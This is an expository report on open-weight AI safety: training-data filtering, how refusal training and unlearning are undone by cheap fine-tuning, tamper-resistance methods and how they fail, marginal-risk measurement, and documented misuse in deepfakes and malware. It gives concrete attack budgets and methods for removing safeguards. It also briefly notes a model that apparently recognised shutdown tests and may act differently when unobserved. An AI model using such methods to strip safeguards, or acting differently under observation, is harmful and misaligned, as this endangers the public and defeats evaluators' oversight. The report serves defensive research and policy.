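Several large developers filter their training data, but outsiders know few details. OpenAI wrote in the documentation for gpt-oss that it had removed harmful material, especially on hazardous biology. O'Brien and colleagues looked at public statements from companies including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, and found none that explained precisely what the company had removed, how much, or how it had checked the result. In a separate post, O'Brien noted that developers of open models had published little about filtering.

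Biderman told Fortune (2025) that companies are "incredibly secretive" and keep their training methods quiet for competitive reasons and because they worry about copyright claims. This makes Moonshot's comparison of filtered and unfiltered models unusual, and Maier suggests that other developers should report the same comparison. The comparison is limited as evidence because Moonshot chose the filtered version for its open release, so outsiders cannot compare it with the unfiltered one.

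Auditors can fine-tune a published model to see how quickly an ability returns, but they can't tell from the weights whether a low score comes from careful filtering or from the model being weak in that subject. To tell the difference, they would have to see the training data or a list of what the developer removed. The difference matters for the next release, because a model that scored low only because it was weak may be followed by a more capable one.

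Developers have a safety reason to keep that list private, since an attacker could use it to see which documents to put back. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and their filtering code, but not the documents they had removed. Maiwald and colleagues withheld even the weights of their protein models.

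## Whether training can make safeguards hard to remove

A developer has to filter data before training, so filtering can't help with a finished model that has already learned about dangerous subjects. The developer can only train such a model further and hope the change lasts. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes the aim as making a safeguard's removal take an effort closer to full retraining than to a few steps of fine-tuning. The methods that come closest to this aim use a large share of the computing needed to train the model again.

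### What refusal training changes

In refusal training, a developer trains a model on harmful requests paired with refusals, adjusting the weights until a refusal is the most likely reply. Nothing in this process rewards the model for forgetting what it has learned. For example, doctors need to know how a nerve agent affects the body to treat poisoning, so the developer wants to keep that knowledge in the model and change only how it responds to requests that look malicious. A small change in the weights is enough to do this, and another small change can reverse it.

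According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), one group of researchers undid the safety training of the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 2-Chat in 2023 for under $200 of computing. Another group that year needed only about 100 examples to undo a model's safety training.

Later models have done no better. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, including five with extra defences. It scored replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how willing, specific and convincing the help was. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge. Every model scored above 0.74 under its most damaging attack. In smaller trials, models with 32 billion and 70 billion weights reached 0.88 and 0.93, so larger size did not protect them.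 Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened refusals, so a company can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards while adapting it to its own work.

### Unlearning mostly hides knowledge

Unlearning is further training meant to make a model lose knowledge. The developer collects a "forget set" of text on the dangerous subject and a "retain set" of ordinary text. The simplest method then minimises

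−L(forget) + L(retain),

where L is the model's error in predicting the next token. The minus sign rewards bigger errors on the dangerous text, and the second term punishes errors on everything else. Other methods, such as circuit breaking, work on the model's internal activity instead.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested eight such methods on a Llama model with 8 billion weights. The original model answered 70% of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly. The method that best balanced forgetting with general ability lowered this to 26%, about the score expected from guessing. The most effective tampering attack then raised it to 66%. None of the fine-tuning attacks took more than 16 steps, and for six of the eight methods a single step restored more than 25 percentage points.

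A model can't recover this fast if it has to learn virology from scratch. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) suggests testing whether fine-tuning on unrelated text brings the knowledge back, which shouldn't happen if the knowledge is gone. Unlearned models tend to fail this test. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes one case in which fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples restored most of a model's hazardous abilities. It also reports the conclusion that unlearning is about as robust as refusal training, because both mainly hide knowledge. By contrast, the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* learned nothing more about biothreats when fine-tuned on Wikipedia text.

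### Training against a simulated attacker

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to prepare a model for tampering by attacking it over and over during training. Their method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), starts from a model that has already been through a simpler form of unlearning or refusal training. Each round then has four steps:

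1. The trainer copies the model and fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker might.
2. The trainer measures how much of the harmful ability has returned.
3. The trainer works out which change to the copy's weights would reduce that ability, and applies it to the original weights.
4. The trainer adds a correction that protects ordinary ability.

The third step is a shortcut in which TAR treats a change in the original weights as if it passed through the attack unchanged. An exact calculation would trace the change through all 64 steps of the attack, which may not be feasible for a large model. For biology, Tamirisa and colleagues ran 750 rounds.

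In symbols, the trainer looks for the weights θ that minimise

α · E[D(A(θ))] + β · R(θ).

A is a simulated attack drawn at random from a set, and A(θ) is the weights the attacker ends up with. D measures how dangerous those weights are, and E is the average over the attacks. R measures the damage to ordinary ability. α and β determine how much each goal counts, and for biology Tamirisa and colleagues set them to 4 and 1.

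Without R, the trainer could get a perfect result by overwriting the model with noise, which would make it safe and useless. R has two parts:

R(θ) = L(θ) + ‖h(θ) − h(θ₀)‖².

L is again the error in predicting ordinary text. The second part penalises the squared distance between the model's internal activity on that text, h(θ), and its activity before the first round, h(θ₀). This encourages the model to keep processing harmless text in much the same way as before.

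D was difficult to choose. The researchers tried making the attacker's prediction errors on dangerous text as large as possible, but the errors rose sharply for the first few steps of the simulated attack and then fell back, so an attacker only had to continue. They got better results by rewarding the model for being uncertain after the attack, with its predictions spread as evenly as possible over all the tokens that might come next. Trained this way, the model eventually resisted the simulated attack at every step.

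In 2024, TAR's results looked like a breakthrough. An undefended Llama model with 8 billion weights scored 70.5% on the biology questions. TAR reduced this to 28.1%, and the score averaged only 35.2% after 26 attacks, which used 500 steps by default. Under the same attacks, a model trained with a standard unlearning method rose from 31.2% to 64.9%. TAR was less effective at protecting refusals. After tampering, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time with TAR, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training.

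TAR also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by an average of 10.6 points across the biology, chemistry and hacking versions. The undefended model scored about 68% and guessing earns 25%, so the defence removed about a quarter of the model's advantage over guessing. Few companies would accept that loss in a product. Tamirisa and colleagues also reported that TAR was less effective against some kinds of fine-tuning that differed from the simulated attacks.

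### What happened when others repeated the tests

Qi and colleagues repeated three of the attacks on the published TAR model, using the original test code and a budget of 1,000 steps per attack. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and the third raised the biology score to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the chance elements of training. The best run of each attack scored above 60%, close to the undefended model's score.

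Other small changes also affected the results, including changes to the training software and the format of the questions. One version of the TAR model scored no better than guessing on biology questions, but got over 45% right when the researchers put them in another format. A second defence, RepNoise, had similar problems. Qi and colleagues quote a claim that TAR could resist up to 5,000 training steps, whereas the final version of the TAR paper claims hundreds.

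Averages are a poor guide here because an attacker can try again. Suppose an attack succeeds one time in five. A table of average results would make the defence look strong, but someone who repeats the attack ten times has a

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

chance of at least one success. Someone with a downloaded copy can fail in private and keep the best result.

Defences in this field often perform worse in outside tests than in their inventors' own. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that papers on new defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but that the best defences hold for only several hundred training steps when outside teams test them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the same figure.

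*TamperBench* ran the same tests on seven defences across three models, and none of the defences withstood all the attacks while keeping the model's ordinary abilities. TAR lowered the average harmfulness score after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. A version that TAR's inventors published did better against the worst attack but scored 0.18 on general knowledge, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Part of that drop occurred because the model did not answer in the required format.

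The defences did better against weak attacks. Hossain and colleagues tried fine-tuning with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data, and adjusted two of the defences to resist it. One, Booster, cut the harmfulness score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, but only to 0.41 on another. This attack resembles what might happen when a company fine-tunes a model on many customer messages, including a few bad ones, so these defences may be more useful against accidents than against attackers.

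### Newer methods, tested on short attacks

Researchers have kept improving unlearning. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) adds a new technique to an existing method. After three passes through the relearning data, accuracy on biology questions rose from 26% to 51% with the older method but stayed at about 26% with the improved version. When the attacker used 60 examples, accuracy reached 63% with the older method and 36% with the new one. That is a real gain, but 60 examples is a tiny attack compared with the 300 million tokens O'Brien and colleagues used against their filtered models.

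Progress is also hard to judge because a method can do well in one paper and poorly in another. The survey of unlearning for cyber defence includes a report that adding a technique called sharpness-aware minimisation to an older method matches TAR's robustness with much less computing. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compared sharpness-aware minimisation with a new technique and found that its benefits were inconsistent and that it often reduced the model's ordinary ability. In *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), the unlearned knowledge eventually returned with every method, and only the time this took differed.

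### Copying the behaviour into a fresh model

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, found a more promising route by asking why models recover unlearned knowledge so quickly. They trained one small model on English and Korean, and a second on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until the two gave almost identical outputs. When both were then trained on Korean, the originally bilingual model learned it much faster, so its weights still held knowledge that no longer showed in its answers.

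The researchers also trained a new model, starting from random weights, to imitate the same English-only model. The new model learned Korean about as slowly as the one it imitated. It had learned only that model's behaviour and had no earlier weights that could have retained Korean.

A developer can make a model unlearn a capability and then distill the model, which means training a new one on its outputs. The new model learns the first model's behavior but gains little of the knowledge that unlearning suppressed without removing. In tests on Korean and on arithmetic, some of these new models resisted relearning almost as well as models trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. The unlearning step needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document.

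Starting again from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old weights only partly. They call this method UNDO. It replaces the weights θ with

(1 − α)θ + αβN,

where N is random noise and β sets its strength. (This α has nothing to do with the one in TAR.) With α at 0, nothing changes. With both α and β at 1, only noise remains. The developer then repairs the damaged model by training it to imitate the unlearned one. More damage gives more protection but takes longer to repair. At its strongest, UNDO matched perfect filtering with 60–80% of the computing needed for retraining.

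The main experiments used models of about 100 million weights, tiny by current standards. On a model with 2 billion weights and real questions about biology and hacking, UNDO still slowed relearning, but the general knowledge score fell by nearly 5 points, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they did too little repair, since they used text amounting to only 0.015% of the original training data. Developers of frontier models would find it hard to justify spending another 60% of the original training cost. But many developers already distil large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and they could add unlearning beforehand at little extra cost.

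### Missing knowledge does not guarantee slow learning

Even a model that truly lacks some knowledge may learn it quickly. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) proves this with a model whose one relevant weight, a, multiplies the input. The forbidden task is to return the input unchanged, which requires a = 1. The developer releases the model with a = 0, so it always outputs 0, which reveals nothing about the task. A single training step can still move a from 0 to 1, because the model's structure already suits the task and only the value of a is wrong.

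Rosati and colleagues also tested the models from *Deep Ignorance*, using the fact that two sets of weights can give exactly the same answers and still respond differently to training. After an attack of 293 steps, the unfiltered model answered 60.0% of a held-out set of questions correctly and the filtered one 45.3%. When the researchers put the filtered model into a mathematically equivalent form, it reached 54.0%, which reduced the advantage of filtering from about 15 points to 6.

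Rosati and colleagues suggest that filtering may add little or no resistance of its own. These numbers don't fully support that claim, because a gap remained, there were only three runs, which varied widely, and the attack was much shorter than the 10,000 steps in the original study. Their mathematical argument is stronger. A developer can't guarantee slow recovery just by showing that information is absent from the weights, but must also make assumptions about how the attacker will train the model.

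### What a claim of durability has to specify

Safe makers solved a similar problem long ago. As Qi and colleagues explain, a safe rated TL-15 can withstand 15 minutes of attack by an expert burglar with a limited set of common tools. The rating doesn't mean that nobody can open the safe, but a bank can use it to decide whether 15 minutes is long enough for the police to arrive.

A comparable claim about a model might read: "With full access to the weights, 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of biology text, the best of 20 attempts scores below 35% on WMDP-Bio while keeping 90% of the model's general ability." An outsider could check that claim, and each part rules out a way it could mislead. The budget lets readers work out who has the resources for the attack. Reporting the best attempt matters because an average could hide a few successful attacks.

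The condition about general ability stops testers from counting a ruined model as dangerous. When Hossain and colleagues chose the settings that made one model look most harmful, its general knowledge score fell from 59% to 18%, so it probably wasn't much use even though it no longer refused requests.

Evidence for the claim should also show that the attack works on a model without the defence. *Distance Is Not Enough* describes attack settings that recovered nothing from any method, so surviving one of them is not evidence that a defence works. *TamperTest*, a testing framework, measures the model throughout the attack, because two defences that end at the same score may have failed at very different times.

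Tampering can also help evaluate hosted models. Che and colleagues compared fine-tuning with five prompt attacks for extracting knowledge. The better of two kinds of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of 65 models. AISI then tried prompt attacks that most of the team had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat them on 60 of the 65. Evaluators can therefore use tampering to estimate cautiously what future prompt attacks might achieve. However, all 65 models came from the same Llama model, so the pattern may not hold for others.

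### What a higher cost buys

The cost of an attack is roughly

n × c + d,

where n is the number of steps, c is the price of each step, and d covers the data and the skilled work. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a forum post, estimates that the 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance* cost about $200, or 2 cents a step. Maiwald and colleagues' estimate was $50. At the higher price, going from 16 steps to 10,000 raises the computing bill from 32 cents to $200. Casper and colleagues likewise warn that an attack of thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

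The cost of the original training also sets a ceiling on n × c, because an attacker who had to spend that much could build an unprotected model instead. The original training in *Deep Ignorance* took about 1,800 times as much computing as the attack, so the ceiling for that model is around $360,000. It would be far higher for a frontier model, which leaves more room for a strong defence. However, the forum post's author knew of no rigorous study of how the number of steps changes as models grow.

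Making safeguards even modestly harder to remove can stop people who are just curious or who lack the skill to fine-tune a model. It may also delay the first tampered copy, which gives defenders a little more time to patch software. But as with filtering, once someone uploads a tampered copy, others can use it without having to remove the safeguards themselves. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

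This limits how far a release decision can rely on such defences. DeepSeek's rules for its middle tier favour safeguards that still work after publication. On present evidence, a developer could argue that tamper-resistant training makes careless users less likely to strip a model's safeguards by accident, but not that it would stop a criminal group with a few thousand dollars from removing them.

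### Sixteen open problems

Casper and colleagues think that practical defences can at best make harmful fine-tuning burdensome, because enough training on enough data can undo any safeguard. They list 16 unsolved technical problems in five areas.

| Area | What researchers still need to work out |
|---|---|
| Training data | Which abilities filtering can remove, how to filter at scale and in many languages, and when harmless text can still teach something dangerous |
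| Training methods | How to make unlearning last, how to give a model false beliefs about dangerous procedures without side effects, and how to stop it from using dangerous documents that a user supplies |
| Tampering tests | Which attacks represent the worst case, how to compare results, how to find the attacks and defences that matter without trying every combination, and how to test thousands of models |
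| Staged release | How to split a model between the user's computer and the developer's without making it slow or letting the user reconstruct the hidden part, and whether special hardware or encryption could control access |
| Tracing | How to recognise copies of a model, work out which model another came from, and prove how someone trained it |

Some of the staged-release ideas would avoid the weakness of trained-in safeguards by not giving users the whole working model. For example, a developer could publish an encrypted model and keep sole control of the step that prepares each request for it. According to Casper and colleagues, existing systems of this kind are practical only for models with tens of millions of weights. Kimi K3 has tens of thousands of times as many. If the method worked at that size, users could store the model on their own machines but would need the developer's cooperation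 for every request. The developer could refuse a request or cut off a user, as the host of a closed model can.

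## How much misuse a release adds, and how it is measured

Nobody can yet make safeguards in published weights permanent, so a developer has to ask how much harm the weights could do once the safeguards are gone. The harm a release makes possible beyond what people can already do is called its marginal risk. A model adds almost nothing if it repeats instructions from a library book, but it may add a lot if it explains a step no book covers.

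The marginal risk of a release, meaning the risk it adds, depends on what the release is compared with. Suppose a novice attempting a dangerous procedure has a 1% chance of success with web search, 3% with a closed model and its safeguards, 4% with the best existing open model, and 4.5% with a new open model. The new model's marginal risk is 3.5 percentage points compared with web search, 1.5 compared with the closed model, and 0.5 compared with the older open model. All three figures are correct, and people who disagree about whether open models are dangerous may be using different ones.

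### Two threats, two answers

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed a six-step method, based on threat modelling in computer security, to make such disagreements easier to settle. They applied it to two examples, using what they knew in early 2024.

| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Making sexual images of real people |
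|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Hackers, from individuals to states, search programs for weaknesses | Individuals and online groups target people they know or public figures |
| Existing risk without open models | Attackers already have fuzzers and free hacking tools | People already use Photoshop and face-swapping tools, and one Telegram bot made over 100,000 such images |
| Existing defences | Layered security, patches and rewards for reporting flaws | Platforms can remove images, but the software runs on ordinary devices |
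| Evidence of marginal risk | No known case of attackers succeeding this way with an open model | Several incidents with clear harm; users can tune a model to depict one person |
| Ease of defending against the new risk | Defenders can use the same models and know their own systems better | Hard, though authorities can act against specially tuned models and the people who share the images |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | Defenders keep access to the best tools and invest in using them | People will go on misusing the models already published |

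Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be low for finding software flaws and considerable for making fake sexual images. Nobody can recall the weights in either case. The risks differ because software defenders had good tools of their own, while the people targeted by fake images had very few.

Their first judgement has held up poorly because it assumed that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. By late 2026 anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which solved 81% of the tasks in Moonshot's own test of exploiting real flaws. The last step of the method, writing down assumptions, is useful because it helps an analyst tell when one stops being true.

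Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier analyses, each on a different kind of misuse, and found six of them incomplete. Four, on phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons, gave no evidence of marginal risk. These included the 2023 paper in which Elizabeth Seger and colleagues made an early case for outside approval. An incomplete analysis may still reach the right conclusion, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge, but it can't show by itself that open models make the world more dangerous or that they are safe. In November 2026, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* still found that most evaluations did not systematically compare models with existing tools.

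Someone could complete all six steps and still not know whether to publish, because the method does not include weighing risks against benefits or counting what people lose when a developer keeps a model private. It also covers only dangers that somebody has thought of.

### Training gpt-oss to do harm

OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss in 2025 show how a developer can measure marginal risk before a release. The finished model refused dangerous questions, so asking them would have revealed little. It scored zero on one test of planning biological attacks because it refused to answer. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, therefore tried to make the larger of the two gpt-oss models as dangerous as they could. They assumed an attacker who had technical skill, specialist data and millions of dollars for computing but could not train a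 comparable model from scratch.

The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with harmful requests. Afterward, the model almost never refused, and it kept its general ability. The researchers then trained separate versions for biology and hacking.

For biology, gpt-oss practised with a web browser, because OpenAI had already found that browsing greatly improves scores on such tests. The training material included public biology questions and a collection on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that laboratory scientists rarely write down. The researchers also used another OpenAI model, o3, to insert errors into real laboratory procedures, and trained gpt-oss to find them. For hacking, they used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a program to find hidden text. The model had a terminal, hacking tools, and a browser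 that blocked pages containing solutions.

Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed model, and with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. OpenAI had already judged that o3 fell short of "High" capability, which for biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. In the biology tests, the researchers used a version of o3 that did not refuse, to approximate what an attacker might get from the public version with clever prompts.

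The biology version of gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. It was much worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On four more tests, run with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with browsing. It was generally the most capable of the open models, though often by a small margin.

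The version of gpt-oss trained for hacking hardly improved on the original. It scored below o3 on every test, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Removing refusals did not help because the original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks. The trained model also did not try to browse 74% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as stopping too early or wasting time on slow commands. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but doing so on a live network would probably attract attention.

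OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) presents the release as depending on whether an attacker could train the model to High capability in biology, chemistry or hacking, and whether publishing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. An internal safety group reviewed the tests and answered no to the first question. On the second, OpenAI found that another open model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss on most tests. Wallace and colleagues write that their findings contributed to the decision to publish.

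Their comparison probably exaggerated how far gpt-oss was ahead of other open models, because they gave gpt-oss extra training but not its rivals. It is sensible to err in that direction. But they may also have underestimated what an attacker could achieve. Their training sets were fairly small and included no real, previously unknown software flaws. They used a simple harness (the software around the model), and a better one can help a lot, as the researchers who found flaws in Chrome with a mid-tier open model showed. They also did not try adding back the weapons-related documents that OpenAI had filtered out before training.

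OpenAI had also roughly halved several kinds of biology text in gpt-oss's training data. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. Halving the text on a subject seems to lower a model's ability in it far less than removing the dangerous documents, as O'Brien and colleagues did.

A worst-case fine-tuning test measures only what a skilled team got out of a model by a certain date, so it can't show what attackers will get out of the same weights two years later with better methods.

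### An easier comparison for Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab followed a similar approach in July 2026 with Inkling, which has 975 billion weights. Besides its own tests, the company ran a fine-tuning study of the model's worst-case abilities and gave four outside organisations early access. FAR.AI tested whether the model would help with hacking or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while Apollo Research tested for deception and sabotage. Scale AI and Handshake AI covered other misuse and the treatment of vulnerable users. The company's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) concludes that the model did not risk giving people material help beyond what existing open models offered.

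This conclusion was easier to reach than OpenAI's because Inkling was behind several open models when it came out. For example, it scored 63.8% on a test of using a computer's command line, while GLM-5.2 scored 82.7%. An attacker who wanted the most capable open model would have had little reason to choose Inkling.

The card reports how often Inkling refuses harmful requests, but not how the versions with suppressed refusals scored on dangerous tasks. Thinking Machines found no material increase, but readers can't tell how large an increase would have been material or how close the result was. The company says it plans to publish a more detailed framework with conditions for stopping a release.

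### How filters change a result

A company that hosts a model can add safeguards that make it look safer in a test than the published weights will be. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which DeepSeek commissioned, measured this effect by testing the same model with and without additional safeguards. When the testers adapted their prompts to get past the model's defences, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. The additional safeguards improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, depending on the subject. The biggest improvement was in biology, so a test of the hosted service would have overstated the weights' safety most in that area.

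The model did as well as or better than comparable open-weight models with its safeguards on, but it broke safety rules much more often without them. An evaluator who tested only the hosted version might have ranked it among the safest open models.

Concordia AI also found that the model was less capable of causing harm than the best open-weight models in all five areas it tested. That finding would probably put the model in the lowest of DeepSeek's three tiers. Concordia AI warns that a less capable model is not necessarily less risky to deploy, since attackers may prefer a slightly weaker model that does what they ask.

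The model often seemed to recognise that it was in a test, particularly in the shutdown experiments, so it may behave differently in ordinary use. Concordia AI also tested the model only through an API, without retraining the weights, so even the results without safeguards are not a worst case.

Safeguards on a hosted model can also change without notice. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that refusal scores changed from one day to the next, evidence that providers were adjusting their systems. SecureBio tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 with the service's biology filter off throughout, so the results reflect what the model could do.

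### How small increases add up

Comparing each model with the ones already available creates a problem when many developers do it in turn, because the baseline rises with every more dangerous release. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes two possible baselines. A pre-AI baseline is the world without modern AI, for example with the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models that people can already use. OpenAI, Thinking Machines and DeepSeek all rely at least partly on a post-AI baseline.

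Suppose the risk from some kind of misuse starts at 100 units, and seven developers each publish a model that adds 10% to the total left by the one before. The total becomes

100 × 1.1⁷ ≈ 195.

Each developer can truthfully say that its model raised the risk by only 10%, but together the models have nearly doubled it. The increases also grow, from 10 units for the first release to almost 18 for the seventh. This is one reason to state increases in absolute terms, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks, for example, would be far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks, because heart attacks kill far more people.

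Measurement error can hide a gradual rise in risk across releases. Some of the gpt-oss tests had margins of error several percentage points wide. If a test can't reliably detect a 10% increase, seven developers in a row could each add that much and may all report no significant change. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of open releases could raise risk to dangerous levels without any single large step, and advised developers to consider the total risk as well as the risk each release adds.

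The calculation assumes that nothing else changes. If society's defences reduced the total by 10% after every release, it would be about 93 units after the seven releases, slightly lower than at the start. The drift is dangerous when abilities spread faster than defenders can respond, which seems to have happened in hacking since April 2026.

Closed developers make similar comparisons. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to their models' risk relative to competitors' models. This could let a company weaken its protections after a rival released a similar model with weaker ones. Williams and colleagues doubt that a regulator would accept lower standards from an airline because more passengers had died on a competitor's flights.

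A new model may add risk even if an equally capable rival is already available. Some harms grow with the number of users, and a new model brings new users. Two models with different strengths may be more dangerous together than either is alone. A company may also misjudge its rival's model, because it can't see all of the rival's safeguards and may rely on exaggerated public claims about what the model can do. This problem is smaller for open-weight rivals, which anyone can download and test, but it is still significant.

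### The case for a fixed limit

A fixed limit would stop the drift. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) argues that companies or regulators must set a stable level of tolerable risk before they can use marginal comparisons safely. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is especially critical of developers who judge an open release against their own previous one, because they can withdraw neither release. In the example, the first six releases bring the total to 177 units, so a limit of 180 would require the seventh developer to keep its model private.

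Suppose the seventh developer ignores the limit and publishes, bringing the total to 195. An eighth developer then finishes a model that translates medical records very well and adds nothing to what attackers can already download. A strict limit would still stop the eighth developer from publishing. Its users would lose a useful model because of another company's decision, and nobody would be safer. OpenAI and Anthropic give a version of this argument for relaxing protections on their closed models.

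A forum post called *marginal risk is bs* argues that "everyone else is doing it" is a poor excuse for endangering people's lives, and that accepting this excuse makes an agreement to avoid unacceptable risks less likely. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies take account of the models they expect from rivals, each could act recklessly because it assumes the others will.

Both objections are persuasive when a developer's model would add to the misuse that earlier releases made possible, but weaker when it is a near-copy of a published model, because withholding it does not undo the earlier releases. The developer should have to show that its model is a near-copy, with evidence that covers price, ease of use and hardware as well as test scores.

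A fixed limit also has to be a number that someone can estimate. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates each risk factor for particular kinds of attack, such as ransomware against a small company, assuming that attackers get no significant help from AI, and then estimates how AI would change those factors. The first estimates give a baseline that does not move when another model comes out. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes the sources for such estimates, mainly past incidents, statistics and expert judgement. The estimates will be better for common crimes like ransomware than for biological attacks, which have happened too rarely to provide useful statistics.

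*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for setting common minimum thresholds based on expected harm. Its calculation for hacking and biology accounts for how a developer releases the model, so the same ability could be acceptable behind an API but not in published weights.

Any developer can compare its own model with others, but a limit on the total protects people only if someone tracks every developer's releases and the other developers respect the limit.

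### Images: the clearest record of misuse

Tests can only suggest how people might misuse a model. For sexual images, researchers can also look at what people have done.

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, studied deepfake generators, which are versions of open image models tuned to depict a particular person. On Civitai, a site for sharing image models, they found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity", which users had downloaded almost 15 million times since November 2022. Of about 2,000 deepfake models they examined more closely on Civitai and Hugging Face, 96% depicted women. Not all the targets were famous, and one person tagged "Celebrity" had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

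Most of the creators used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a kind of fine-tuning that takes little compute because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. It can take as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a good home computer. Of the 2,804 people who had uploaded such models to Civitai, about half had uploaded only one, and one had uploaded 975.

People could already make deepfakes with Stable Diffusion, an open image model from 2022. In August 2024, the company Black Forest Labs released Flux, an open model that was better and easier to customise, and uploads of deepfake models to Civitai jumped that month. By December, 44% of the new LoRA versions of Flux on the site depicted real people. Some of the growth might have happened anyway, but the timing suggests that a better open model can add to misuse even when an older one is freely available.

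Hawkins and colleagues counted models and downloads, not victims or images. A person may download a model several times and never use it, or make thousands of pictures from a single download. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not generate any images themselves. They inferred sexual purposes from labels, and 14.5% of the celebrity models had the tag "sexy". Creators have a reason to hide such purposes because Civitai forbids sexual depictions of real people.

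The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse imagery, counted images instead. In 2023 it found that users of one dark-web forum had posted more than 20,000 AI-generated images in a month. Its analysts examined about 11,000 and judged nearly 3,000 of those criminal. They reported that offenders favoured open models, which they could run offline without anyone noticing. Counting images measures harm more directly than counting downloads, but it includes only images that offenders chose to share where analysts could reach them.

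Hosting sites can have some effect on misuse. Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models designed to produce child sexual abuse material, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models there for making photorealistic images of children. Civitai's rules on models for making deepfakes of adults were less clear and more weakly enforced, and the site hosted more than 34,000 "Celebrity" models.

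### Hacking: few cases in public view

There is much less public evidence of attackers using open-weight models to hack. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team reported one of the clearest cases, malware emailed to government officials. The malware sent requests to Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen 2.5-Coder, which wrote commands for collecting information and files from the victim's computer. The team linked the malware, with moderate confidence, to the Russian hacking group APT28.

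Weeks after OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models, the security company ESET found ransomware that used the smaller model to write its attack code. The ransomware turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University, so it shows that the idea is workable but is not a case of criminal use.

Both discoveries depended on clues that a careful attacker could avoid leaving. The malware in Ukraine contained its prompts and contacted the model through Hugging Face's online service. If the attackers had used a private copy of the model to write the commands in advance, investigators would have seen ordinary malicious code with no sign of which model, if any, had written it.

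Reports of misuse therefore come disproportionately from hosted models. Anthropic can describe nine months of attacks involving Claude because the attackers used its servers. Semafor, citing The New York Times, reported that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria were mostly using closed models to plan attacks. The militants may prefer closed models, or their use of those models may be easier to discover.

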